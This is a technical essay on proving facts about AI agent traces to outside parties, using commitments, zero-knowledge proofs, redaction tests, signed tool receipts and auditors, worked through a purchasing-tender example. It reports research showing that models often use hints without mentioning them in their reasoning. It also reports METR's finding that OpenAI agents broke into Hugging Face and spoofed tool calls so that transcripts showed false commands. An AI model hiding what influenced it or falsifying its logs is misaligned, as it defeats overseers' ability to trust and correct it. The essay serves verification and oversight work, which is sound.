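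The company should therefore publish only the root and keep the trace on its own systems. It shouldn't back up the trace by putting an encrypted copy in a public log or on a blockchain, because it could never delete that copy. A company that rents its model can safely commit to the encrypted reasoning it received from the provider, but opening that step would give B the encrypted block. If the company stores the block in a separate leaf, it can open the rest of the step without revealing the block.

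### Hiding everything that depends on the secret

Revealed text gives away information about A's price only if the model would be more likely to write it after some prices than after others. The company should therefore hide every step whose wording could depend on the price. These are step 4, which contains the quote; step 6, which compares the quotes; and step 7, which checks the price against the budget.

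Step 8 also depends on the price, because the order would have gone to B if A had quoted more than 905. The company wants to prove that A quoted no more than 905 anyway, so revealing the winner does no further harm. But the model's account of the order might add that the company "got a bargain". To avoid revealing that remark, the company can store the supplier, part number and date in separate leaves and open only those.

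Hiding whole steps is also safer than blanking out single words. "A saves ▇ against B's quote" still shows that the model subtracted one quote from the other and treated the difference as relevant. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) measured how much such remnants reveal. They collected 514 texts, most of them emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from them. Eleven language models then redacted the texts according to written confidentiality policies, and another model checked which facts a reader could still infer.

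| Method | Sensitive facts removed | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Blanking out words | 36–52% | 73–85% |
| Rewriting the text once | 47–72% | 49–75% |
| Rewriting it twice | 57–81% | 38–65% |

Whichever model blanked out the words, about half or more of the sensitive facts could still be inferred. Rewriting the text removed more of them, but no method removed them all, and the method that removed the most also lost 62% of the harmless facts.

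#### Rewriting an agent's trace

Rewriting may work better when the owner knows exactly what to protect. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) studies agents whose instructions contain proprietary know-how, such as formulas, thresholds and ways to recover from errors. One language model lists these items, a person removes duplicates, and another language model replaces each passage that reveals an item with a general description. The rewritten trace keeps the final output, the order of events and evidence of tool use.

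They tested this on 75 long tasks, from DNA analysis to the calibration of control systems. Agents completed 68.0% of the steps on average without the know-how and 76.5% with it. Agents that learned from the original traces got 44.7% to 67.1% of that gain, depending on how they reused the traces. Agents that learned from the rewritten traces did slightly worse than agents with no traces at all. But the task score doesn't measure whether a reader could still guess a particular threshold, which might be all that B wants.

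Rewriting a step also conflicts with the commitment, because the company can open only the text it committed to and the rewritten step has a different hash. The company could commit to both versions during the run, but B would have no evidence that the rewritten version is accurate unless someone B trusts had compared the two and signed the result. Hiding the whole step avoids this problem.

### Proving a fact instead of showing text

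The company could leave step 6 closed and prove only that A's quote was lower than B's. The leakage would then be much easier to calculate, because the statement leaves 905 possible prices and gives no evidence about which is more likely. If the company opens a sentence from step 6 instead, the leakage depends on the model's word choice, and the company can only estimate that effect.

The visible steps still matter, because B will combine them with whatever the company proves.

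### Testing a redaction before release

The company can try to recover the hidden text itself before B does. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a test in which the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tries to fill in the gaps in a redacted document. The score is the share of hidden tokens it recovers, and a good redaction should score close to zero.

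This score can be low even when the attacker has recovered the secret. If the company hides a 500-token step and the attacker recovers only the price, which may be a single token, the score is 0.2%. A guess of 841 would count as a complete failure, although B would learn almost everything from it. The company should instead test for the secret directly, by having a model estimate the probability of each possible price with and without the revealed text. If the estimates barely change, the text gives that model little evidence of the price.

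The test should also give the attacker everything B might know. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (2025) does this for a method that hides private information by randomly replacing words with similar ones. Its attacker knows the method and its settings, and sees examples of texts before and after alteration. Language models can then use the remaining context to reconstruct the original words. In the purchasing case, the attacker should get B's quote, the redaction rule, the statements the company will prove, and any traces it has already disclosed.

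Ideally, the company would run these tests before the tender, on invented traces with many different prices for A. If it tested only the real trace and hid more steps whenever the attacker succeeded, the extra gaps would reveal something about the price to B. Testing the rule in advance also lets the company compare the attacker's guesses across hundreds of runs, so one lucky or unlucky guess doesn't decide the result.

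If a model fails to recover the hidden text in the company's test, that is evidence only about that model. When the company adjusts the rule until one model fails, another may still succeed, so it should keep at least one model for a final check. B can also store the revealed steps and try again later with a better model. This risk is small for a price that matters only until the next tender, but for trade secrets or medical data the company should reveal less, even if revealing more would pass today's tests.

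## What a valid proof does not establish

Suppose the purchasing company proves that a committed model wrote steps 3 and 6, and A's signature shows that the quote in step 4 is real. B can now trust the text of the trace. But the company may have produced fifty such traces and shown B only the one it liked.

### Choosing among runs

In the original purchase this would hardly matter, because the agent had to pick the lower quote and would do so almost every time. Suppose the next tender instead tells the agent to weigh price against delivery time and reliability. The model picks its words partly at random, so the winner can differ from run to run. If A wins a single run with probability $p$, a company that wants A to win and runs the agent $n$ times gets at least one suitable trace with probability

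$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If A wins only 5% of runs, the probability of at least one win in 50 runs is about 92%. The formula is the same as for spot checks, but here repeated runs help the cheat. All 50 traces are genuine, so the company can prove whichever one it chooses, and it has to pay for only one proof.

VET doesn't prevent this, because it authenticates only the outputs a host delivers, and the host can suppress the others. Grigor and colleagues define a stronger property, "host-independent autonomy", which requires that the host can't significantly influence the agent's decisions by suppression, timing or other covert means. They leave it to future work.

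#### A seed that nobody chose

The best remedy is to leave the company with only one possible output. A model that uses whole-number arithmetic always gives the same output for the same input and seed, so a company that can't change the input or the seed gains nothing by repeating the run.

The seed could combine a secret number from the company with a random number from B, as described earlier. But if the company receives B's number while bidding is still open, it can work out the seed and tell A. A could then keep making small changes to its quote, such as adding a comma, until the agent picks it. A randomness beacon such as Drand, a public service that publishes a new random number at fixed intervals, avoids this. The tender documents would name a beacon value due an hour after bidding closes, and the seed would be

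$$r = H(k \parallel b \parallel t),$$

where $k$ is the company's secret number, $b$ is the beacon value and $t$ is the tender number. The company commits to $k$ before the tender opens and gives every supplier the same commitment.

It also has to fix everything else the model will read before $b$ appears, including the system prompt, the layout and the order of the quotes. Anything left open gives the company more attempts. With ten suppliers, for example, it could list the quotes in over 3.6 million different orders. The output of live tools is harder to fix, because the company can delay a web search until the results change.

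A fixed seed also prevents a company from using a claimed crash to get different output, because repeating the run with the same seed and inputs produces the same words.

This remedy needs an inference proof that covers random sampling. Sable's proof does, but FlashProve's doesn't. A company that rents its model usually can't prove which seed the provider used.

#### Numbered runs in a log

A company in that position can at least record how often it ran the agent. Before each run, it adds a start record to an append-only log. The record contains the tender number, the run number and salted hashes of the prompt and inputs. After the run, the company adds the trace's root, whatever the result. If the winning trace comes from run 37, B can ask what happened in the 36 earlier runs. B can also see any run that has a start record but no root.

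*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) applies similar bookkeeping within a run. The software around the model issues a receipt for every tool call, so a call that the agent's answer leaves out still has a receipt. In Basu's tests, the system caught 94.2% of references to invented tool calls and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. The language model can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the secret key. An operator that controls the software has the key and could forge one, so B would need receipts signed by the tools themselves or by another party it trusts.

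The company has to create the start record before the run. Otherwise, it could run the agent fifty times in private and log the best trace as run 1.

#### Runs outside the log

The company can rehearse on a private machine without any log showing it. If it controls the seed, it can try different seeds until one makes A win, then register a run with that seed and get the same result. The beacon prevents this because the seed doesn't exist until bidding has closed. Fresh randomness on a provider's server also helps, because a successful rehearsal doesn't guarantee the same result in the registered run.

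But the company can still use rehearsals to tune the prompt. It could try hundreds of prompts on invented quotes until one makes A win 60% of the time instead of 5%, then commit to that prompt before the tender. An independent expert who reads the prompt might object to "prefer established partners" but could miss a harmless-looking phrase with the same effect.

The company can also cancel the tender when B wins and start again. One cancellation raises a 5% chance that B loses to just under 10%, but a 40% chance to 64%. Suppliers can see cancellations, so the tender documents should specify when the company may cancel and require it to give a reason.

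### Whether the reasoning caused the decision

Suppose the company ran the agent once, with a fair seed, and the model wrote in step 6 that A won on price and delivery. An inference proof shows that the model wrote this explanation, but not that price and delivery made it choose A. The model also read A's full quote, in which A may have called itself "your preferred partner". That phrase could have swayed the model without the model ever mentioning it.

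#### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, including a professor's opinion and an answer key hidden in metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

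Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that this was because the new hints were more explicit, the judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and the model may have changed. The rate also depends heavily on the classifier used, since one put the overall rate at 69.7% and another at 82.6% for the same responses. B therefore can't take any of these figures as the reliability of a particular agent's reasoning.

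*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that such tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A model does many calculations in parallel, so any short written account must omit some of them. This is a reasonable defence of the models, but B can still be misled by an omission as easily as by a false explanation.

Agents pose a further problem because much of what influences them arrives in tool results. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani et al., 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by placing the same information about a person's preferences, such as their political views, either in the user's message or in a tool result. It measured how often the answer followed the preference without any stated decision to do so in the reasoning. For every model, this happened more often when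 the information was in a tool result, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Telling the models to name their sources narrowed the gap for seven and widened it for four.

The company hides A's quote, which is a tool result, so B can't check it for suspicious phrases. Even if the company revealed all the reasoning, the reasoning might not mention any such phrases.

#### Tasks that are too hard to do silently

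Written reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested this on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with science questions that each model could usually answer correctly. A simple hint gave a wrong answer directly, while a complex hint gave it as a calculation, such as $(X+D) \bmod 4$. With the letters numbered from A = 0, this is $(23+3) \bmod 4 = 2$, or answer C.

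All the models followed simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without mentioning them. GPT-5.5 followed a simple hint without mentioning it 38 percentage points more often than it picked the same wrong answer with no hint. With complex hints, this gap fell to 5 points, and for most models it was close to zero. Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often but almost always said so.

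The experiment can't show why this happened. The models may have been unable to work out the hint silently, or less willing to follow it once they had written out the calculation. Dhoot and colleagues also warn that the models were not told to conceal anything, and that training against a monitor could make them less open.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports an even stronger result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave three models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. In 21,272 runs where using the clue required written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown how it worked the clue out. A separate language model, which saw the problem and the full reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of clue use and raised false alarms in 3.8% of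 honest runs. At those rates, if only one run in a hundred used a clue, about four in five alarms would be false.

METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt may have made them more open about doing so. The detector also read the full reasoning. An auditor with the full trace could use such a detector, but B has only three of the eight steps, and the revealing sentence may be in one of the other five.

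#### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

Hint tests measure whether the reasoning mentions an influence, while other experiments measure whether the answer depends on the written steps at all. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) had 25 open-weight models track four letters as they swapped places between boxes, writing down the new arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one of these arrangements with a wrong one and let the model continue. The largest Qwen3 models tested, with 14 billion parameters, followed the false step to its wrong conclusion 97% to 100% of the time. Without written steps, no model did better than chance on problems with four or more swaps.

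For easy tasks, the result is very different. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning of the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Google's open model. The errors led to a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, where the model usually carried on as if the error weren't there, compared with 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The two sets used different kinds of error, but on one type of hard arithmetic, errors that only changed numbers led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

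These results suggest that B should trust written reasoning most when the task needs many dependent steps, such as reconciling a long list of invoices. Choosing between two quotes is much easier, so the model could decide on A before it starts writing step 6 and then write a sensible justification.

#### Testing the decision itself

B can check how the decision changes when the input changes, without relying on the explanation. Suppose the company runs the committed model 100 times on the original quotes and 100 times with the suppliers' names swapped, using seeds derived from the beacon. If A's offer wins 90 runs under A's name but only 40 under B's, the name influenced the choice, regardless of the explanation in step 6.

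The company could use inference proofs to show B these counts without revealing the quotes. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token trace, 200 proofs would cost about $13, plus the cost of adding zero knowledge. This is only a construction from existing parts, and it detects only the influences someone thinks to vary. Exchanging the names wouldn't expose the effect of a flattering phrase that stayed in the quote. Varying the price could also help B narrow down A's real quote.

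### False impressions from true excerpts

Even if the reasoning is faithful, the company can choose excerpts that give a false picture of it. There are 9,880 ways to pick three steps from a 40-step trace, and every selection passes the same checks. For example, the company could reveal a planning step in which the agent says it will compare both suppliers on delivery, and hide a later step in which it rejects B because of an anonymous complaint. B would see only true text and conclude that the choice was based on delivery.

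An operator that reveals an agent's final answers and hides its reasoning will often hide the only place where the agent mentions what influenced it. Young searched for words that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. These counts are rough because they rely on keywords.

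Hiding the instructions can be just as misleading. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined how models reason when they have to stay faithful to a source text. In 65.1% of the reasoning it classified from Claude Sonnet, the model overrode the task with a justification, for example by arguing that the source was misinformation. Someone who reads only this reasoning may find it responsible because they can't see the task the model overrode. Similarly, "B is new to us, so A is the cautious choice" sounds prudent unless B knows that the agent was instructed to ignore past dealings.

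A redaction rule fixed before the run stops the company from picking flattering excerpts afterwards, but the rule can still omit the decisive step by accident. The best safeguard is an expert, chosen in advance, who reads the whole trace and signs a statement that the disclosed steps represent it fairly.

### A flaw in the program being proved

All these proofs also depend on software. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, published by Google's Quantum AI group in March 2026, estimated how large a quantum computer would have to be to break the cryptography that protects many cryptocurrencies. Google had designed a more efficient quantum circuit, a list of operations for such a computer, but withheld it so that attackers couldn't use it and published a zero-knowledge proof instead.

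Google claimed to have a circuit of a certain size that correctly performed point addition, a central step of the attack, on most inputs. To prove this, Google wrote an ordinary program that read the secret circuit, simulated it on 9,024 random inputs and counted the resources it used. SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine, then proved that the program had run correctly and accepted the circuit.

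*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how, in April, the security company Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better circuit than Google's. The last row gives the number of Toffoli gates, which are especially resource-intensive operations on a quantum computer.

| Resource | Google's circuit with fewer gates | Google's circuit with fewer qubits | Forged proof |
|---|---|---|---|
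| Total operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2.1 million | 2.7 million | 0 |

Trail of Bits didn't break SP1 or the mathematics behind it. It found two main flaws in Google's program.

The program didn't check that the secret circuit was in a valid format, presumably because each check makes the proof slower to produce. It used one list of instructions to count each operation and another to carry it out. Trail of Bits gave an operation a code outside the permitted range, which made the program skip the count and go straight to carrying out the operation. The forged circuit used almost 6 million Toffoli gates, but the program counted none.

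The program also didn't check that an operation's inputs and output were different qubits. A Toffoli gate changes a qubit $q_3$ to $q_3 \oplus (q_1 \wedge q_2)$, where $\oplus$ is "exclusive or" and $\wedge$ is "and". If all three are the same qubit, the result is $q \oplus (q \wedge q) = 0$. This erases the qubit's value, which a quantum gate can't do because it has to be reversible. Trail of Bits could therefore use a conventional circuit that wouldn't work on a quantum computer.

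The forged proof passed Google's own verification code and was indistinguishable from an honest one. Google corrected the program and left its scientific claims unchanged. In June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) openly described two circuits of similar size, one with 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million Toffoli gates. These circuits were independent evidence that Google's figures were realistic. Their publication also meant that withholding Google's circuit had kept such designs from the public for only about three months.

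An operator could exploit the same kind of flaw in a program that checks agent traces. Suppose the program adds up all steps of type 4, "payment", and ignores types it doesn't recognise. The operator could label a payment as type 19, which leaves it out of the total, and still produce a valid proof that total payments stayed under the limit. The program should reject any trace that contains an unknown type.

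The best protection is to publish the program and pay outsiders to attack it before anyone relies on its proofs. Trail of Bits says it found the flaws only because Google had released a well-documented simulator. B's experts can't examine hidden predicates in this way, which is another argument against them. Formal verification, as in FlashProve, can also rule out many errors.

Proofs made with a flawed program remain unreliable after the program is corrected. Each program has its own verification key, and the forged proof used the same key as Google's originals. If the purchasing company finds such a flaw, B should reject every proof made under the old key and ask for new ones. The company can produce them only if it has kept the traces and salts.

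## Choosing what to reveal, what to prove and whom to trust

The purchasing company has six main ways to convince B, which differ in who sees the hidden steps and whom B has to trust. For example, an auditor who reads the whole trace doesn't need a proof program that someone might fool, but does see A's price.

| Approach | What stays hidden, and from whom | Whom or what B trusts | Cost | What B gets |
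|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | All hidden steps, from everyone outside the company | The proof program, and the sources of tool results | Milliseconds for a price limit, minutes of GPU time for a model's reasoning | Proof of one exact statement |
| Commitment with spot checks | Unopened steps, from B | B's own ability to spot a fabricated step | Milliseconds | Proof that the opened steps were in the record, and a probability for the rest |
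| Trusted hardware | All hidden steps, from everyone outside the hardware | The chip's maker and the chip's security | Close to that of an ordinary run | A signed statement of which program ran and what it output |
| Signed tool receipts | Data that the receipt stores only as a hash, from B | Whoever holds the signing key | Under 15 ms per response | Evidence that a tool call happened and what it returned |
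| Auditor with full access | Everything, from everyone except the auditor | The auditor's honesty and judgement | Days of expert work | An opinion, which can cover fairness |
| Trace divided among auditors | The complete trace, from each auditor | Most auditors voting honestly, and none pooling what they saw | Seconds to minutes, or longer with human auditors | A vote on each part |

Trusted hardware seems to offer the best trade-off in the table. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes it as fast but dependent on the chip vendor and on the code inside the protected area. Song adds that it ties a service to particular chips. Zhou points out that an agent on attested hardware can still gain new tools without anyone noticing, so the attestation should cover the list of tools as well as the program.

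Spot checks can cover a model's calculations as well as its text. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, committing to all the intermediate values of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, while the older proof system zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a full proof. The faster method is less private and less certain, because the operator has to reveal the values and weights that the check opens, and the verifier has to assume that a different model would produce visibly different values.

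### Receipts instead of proofs

Basu argues that personal assistants need signed receipts, not zero-knowledge proofs. Proofs take minutes per query and need powerful hardware. They also show only that the model ran correctly, not that its output is true.

A receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of its input and output, the number of results and a few extracted facts. If the agent tells its user that a search found five emails and the receipt lists three, the software flags the claim. Basu tested this on 1,800 responses in four languages, 1,200 of which contained planted errors. The system caught 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses and added about 12 milliseconds of delay. A trained classifier caught 68%, and asking the model twice and comparing the answers caught 45%.

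The figure of 91% doesn't match the paper's breakdown by type of error. The benchmark contains equal numbers of six types, and their detection rates average 87%, ranging from 78.4% for invented web sources to 94.2% for invented tool calls. Either figure is well above those for the alternatives, though planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

The argument about proving time is weaker now than when Basu made it. zkLLM, one of the systems Basu cites, took 803 seconds to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues list the start-up Attestable's prover at 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. At that rate, 2,048 tokens would take 39 seconds. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token, partly because Sable ran on a faster graphics card and doesn't hide anything.

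Even 39 seconds is too long a delay for an assistant that should answer immediately. But the proof can come after the answer, as with FlashProve, and B can easily wait a minute or a day for the proof.

Basu's point about truth still holds for inference proofs. But a zero-knowledge proof can also cover a signed receipt, as it can cover A's signed quote.

Basu's receipts wouldn't work for disputes between companies because they use HMAC, in which the same secret key creates and checks a signature. B would need the key to check a receipt, and could then use it to forge one. The tools should instead use ordinary digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key.

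### Dividing the trace among auditors

A company that doesn't want any one outsider to see its whole trace can split it. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to break the reasoning into a hierarchy of goals, strategies, tactics, steps and operations. Each part goes to several auditors, who may be programs, language models or people. Auditors see only the parts assigned to them. They submit hashes of their votes first and reveal the votes later, so they can't copy each other. A blockchain records the votes, and auditors gain or lose money depending on how they vote.

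On 200 reasoning traces with known errors, TRUST was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote among language models. When the researchers flipped 20% of the votes, the scores fell to 63.4% and 61.4%. The paper says the advantage grows as more votes are corrupted, but in these figures it shrinks from 3.7 percentage points to 2. In a small test with 15 doctoral students and ten school mathematics problems, TRUST had an F1 score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and the students working without it scored 0.77.

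The main experiments measure accuracy, not how well splitting hides a trace. The protection is probably weak against auditors who work together. Huang and colleagues aim for correct results even if 30% of participants are malicious. If five randomly chosen auditors see each part, at least one member of that 30% will see

$$1-0.7^5\approx 83\%$$

of the parts. Adding auditors makes the vote more reliable but exposes more of the trace.

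Splitting also protects a method better than it protects a single fact. A competitor who wants to distill a model needs long stretches of its reasoning, but one part of step 6 may be enough to reveal A's price. And an auditor who sees only step 6 can't tell whether the agent dropped a criterion it set in step 3.

### What METR saw and could publish

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms on which outsiders examined the agents' traces.

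Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, which it said were unredacted, and over 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. The investigators could interview staff and request more data. They couldn't query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, and the agreement limited them to seven questions.

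METR was free to publish the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over a hundred verbatim excerpts of reasoning. OpenAI allowed at most thirty in the published report, so METR paraphrased the rest. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions.

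Readers have to trust that METR's paraphrases are accurate, and METR had to rely on OpenAI for the data. To test whether the data were complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts they came from. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

### Proofs for everyone or for one verifier

Anyone can check an ordinary proof file, so B could forward it to a court, a newspaper or A's other customers. A designated-verifier proof convinces only B. In 1996, Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo described a way to make one. The company proves the statement "A's quote is below 905, or I know B's secret key", without showing which half is true. B knows that nobody else has its key, so it can conclude that A's quote is below 905. A newspaper can't conclude this, because B could have made the proof with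 its own key.

One version of Zhou's system for certifying agents uses designated-verifier proofs and partly hidden certificates. Checking takes 13.8 milliseconds in this version, compared with 97 microseconds in the version that uses ordinary signatures and hashes.

B can still tell people what it learned, but it can't prove it to them. That protection fails if B keeps its key in trusted hardware that only checks proofs, because B can then show others that it could not have forged the proof. If B may need to take a complaint to a tribunal, it should insist on an ordinary proof.

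Some checks convince only the party that runs them. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a customer who encrypts a prompt so that the provider can run the model without reading it. The customer hides in the prompt a few test tokens for which it already knows the model's correct scores. Wrong scores show that the provider used a different model. A variant of this check was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method for one pass of Llama-2-7B. The check could help a purchasing company that rents an open-weight model and wants to keep A's price from the provider. It wouldn't convince B, because the company knows the test tokens and could invent the whole exchange.

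### Proving every run or only disputed ones

At Sable's price of 6.4 cents per trace, a company with 10,000 purchases a year could prove every run for \$640, plus the cost of adding zero knowledge. A model provider with a billion users couldn't do the same, since proving a reply takes many times as much computation as writing it.

Committing takes little compute, so most operators should commit to every run and prove only those that are disputed or randomly selected. The operator then has to keep each trace with its salts, seed and exact model version until the deadline for complaints. The contract should treat a lost record as a failed proof. Otherwise, an operator with something to hide could delete the record to avoid proving the run.

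Random checks deter cheating if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If favouring A is worth \$1,000 to the company and the penalty for a failed proof is \$50,000, proving more than 2% of runs is enough, as long as the proof would expose the favouritism.

### Where to cut the steps

Small leaves make it possible to hide text more precisely, but they remove context that anyone judging the reasoning needs. In Huang and colleagues' test with the students, TRUST's score fell from 0.89 to 0.40 when the software split the reasoning at random or at fixed lengths instead of by its logic. The drop is large, though ten problems are too few to estimate it precisely.

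Cuts in the reasoning should therefore follow its logic. Software should make them by a published rule while the agent runs, so that the company can't choose cuts that suit it.

### How long the secret has to last

When a secret has to last for decades, the company has to consider that B can store the commitments and proofs and attack them later with better computers or mathematics.

A commitment with a 128-bit salt hides the price only from people with limited computing power, which cryptographers call computational hiding. There are $2^{128}$ possible salts for each price and $2^{256}$ possible hashes, so a wrong price almost certainly has no salt that produces the published hash. Someone who could try every salt for each price would find that only 840 fits, but nobody can do this today.

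With a 512-bit salt, every price has about $2^{256}$ salts that produce the same hash, so even unlimited computing power couldn't identify the real price. This property, called statistical hiding, assumes that the hash behaves like a random function, so SHA3-256 is a better choice here than SHA-256, whose internal state is only 256 bits. The longer salt adds 48 bytes per step. Pedersen commitments hide the price perfectly, because for each price exactly one value of $r$ gives the same commitment.

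With statistical hiding, if 870 also fits the commitment, a company with enough computing power could find the matching salt and claim that the price was 870. No commitment can both hide the value and prevent this kind of forgery against unlimited computing power. For most traces, forgery years later is a smaller danger than a leak, because B can check the proof now and have it timestamped, while the company can't take back a leaked secret.

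The same distinction matters when choosing a proof system. Bulletproofs and Wang's NanoZK rely on elliptic curves, as BBS signatures do. A large quantum computer could therefore forge new Bulletproofs, but old ones would still hide their prices. Hash-based systems avoid elliptic curves, and Xia and colleagues consider them plausibly safe against quantum computers. Whether hash-based proofs protect old secrets depends on their salts and masking values. These proofs are also usually much longer than a Bulletproof of a few hundred bytes.

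Cryptography can also be weakened by mathematical attacks that don't need a quantum computer. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement doesn't name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether elliptic curves are affected. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027. Schemes designed to resist quantum computers can have mathematical weaknesses too. In July, Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens one such signature scheme, HAWK.

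An operator with long-lived secrets should use 512-bit salts and check how the data reached it. If A sent its quote over a connection that used elliptic-curve key exchange, someone who recorded the traffic could decrypt it after that exchange was broken, however long the company's salts were.

### Three designs

Each of these designs is a construction from existing parts.

#### Supplier B

The agent was told to buy from whichever supplier quoted less. B therefore needs to know only whether A's real quote was lower, not how the agent reasoned. The company can do without an inference proof and keep steps 2, 3, 6 and 7 closed.

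1. The tender documents state what the company will prove to every losing bidder: that the winner's total price, including delivery and in the same currency, was lower.
2. Before bidding closes, each supplier puts its price in a Pedersen commitment, signs it together with the tender number, part and currency, and posts it on a list that all suppliers can see. Each supplier may post only one.
3. After bidding closes, the suppliers send the company their prices and random values. The company can't leak B's price to A before the deadline because it doesn't know the price yet.
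4. The agent runs, and the company publishes one timestamped root for all suppliers. A's signed commitment has its own leaf in step 4.
5. The company opens steps 1 and 5, A's signed commitment, and the supplier, part and date in step 8. It adds a range proof that the committed price is below 905.

The range proof should be an ordinary one, so that B can show it to a tribunal. A's signed commitment and the range proof are enough to settle the complaint. The Merkle tree serves mainly to prevent later changes to the rest of the trace, in case B alleges something else.

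If reliability also counted in the tender, the company would need a seed that nobody could choose and an expert, appointed in advance, to read the reasoning.

#### A regulator after an incident

A regulator should read the full traces, as METR did, because it has to discover what happened, including things nobody thought to write a predicate for. Dividing the traces among auditors would work badly in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where the agents coordinated and the evidence was spread over many traces.

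Commitments can make this access more reliable. The operator registers each run before it starts and has the roots timestamped at frequent checkpoints. After an incident, the regulator chooses runs from the register, rather than relying on the operator to find them, and recomputes the roots from the full traces and salts. Storage limits don't justify missing records, since even 1,300 transcripts of ten million tokens each would take up only about 52 gigabytes.

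Software that the agent can't access has to write the log. METR estimates that in over 7% of the transcripts it examined, agents had deliberately spoofed tool calls so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. A commitment to such a transcript would have preserved the false entries without detecting them. The tools should therefore sign their own receipts, which the regulator can compare with the trace.

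The regulator sees everything, so it doesn't need zero-knowledge proofs. It can check whether a model wrote a passage by rerunning the model, provided the operator has kept the weights and used reproducible arithmetic.

Commitments are also useful for the public report. If the regulator quotes thirty passages and each has its own leaf, it can publish their salts and hashes so that readers can check the exact wording against the roots. Readers still have to trust the regulator's paraphrases and its choice of passages.

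#### A customer checking a bill

When a provider bills a customer for hidden reasoning tokens, CoIn's audits can catch heavy padding of the bill, but they need a trusted auditor and miss most small-scale padding.

Song's FlashProve-Next fits this case more closely. Its public statement includes the provider's reported token counts. Because the hidden prompts are fixed, the provider can't instruct the model to write more for one customer. But with the default tolerance for forged tokens, a provider whose model wrote 4,000 tokens could add almost 4,000 more and nearly double the bill. With the stricter 10% limit, it could add about 440, an overcharge of 11%.

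The customer doesn't need a proof for every reply. If the provider pads 5% of its replies beyond the limit, a customer who demands proofs for 100 randomly chosen replies will catch it 99.4% of the time. The provider has to commit to the reasoning and the count when it sends each reply, before it knows which replies the customer will choose.

Song's complete timed proofs are for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. For large commercial models, trusted hardware is more practical for now. An attested program counts the tokens as the model generates them and signs the total, and the customer checks the signature. The customer has to trust the chip maker, which is reasonable when the dispute is over a few cents per reply.

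Neither method shows that the reasoning was necessary. A provider could train its model to reason at greater length than it needs to, and every token on the bill would still be genuine. A flat price per answer would remove the incentive to do this, but the provider would then save money by letting the model reason less.
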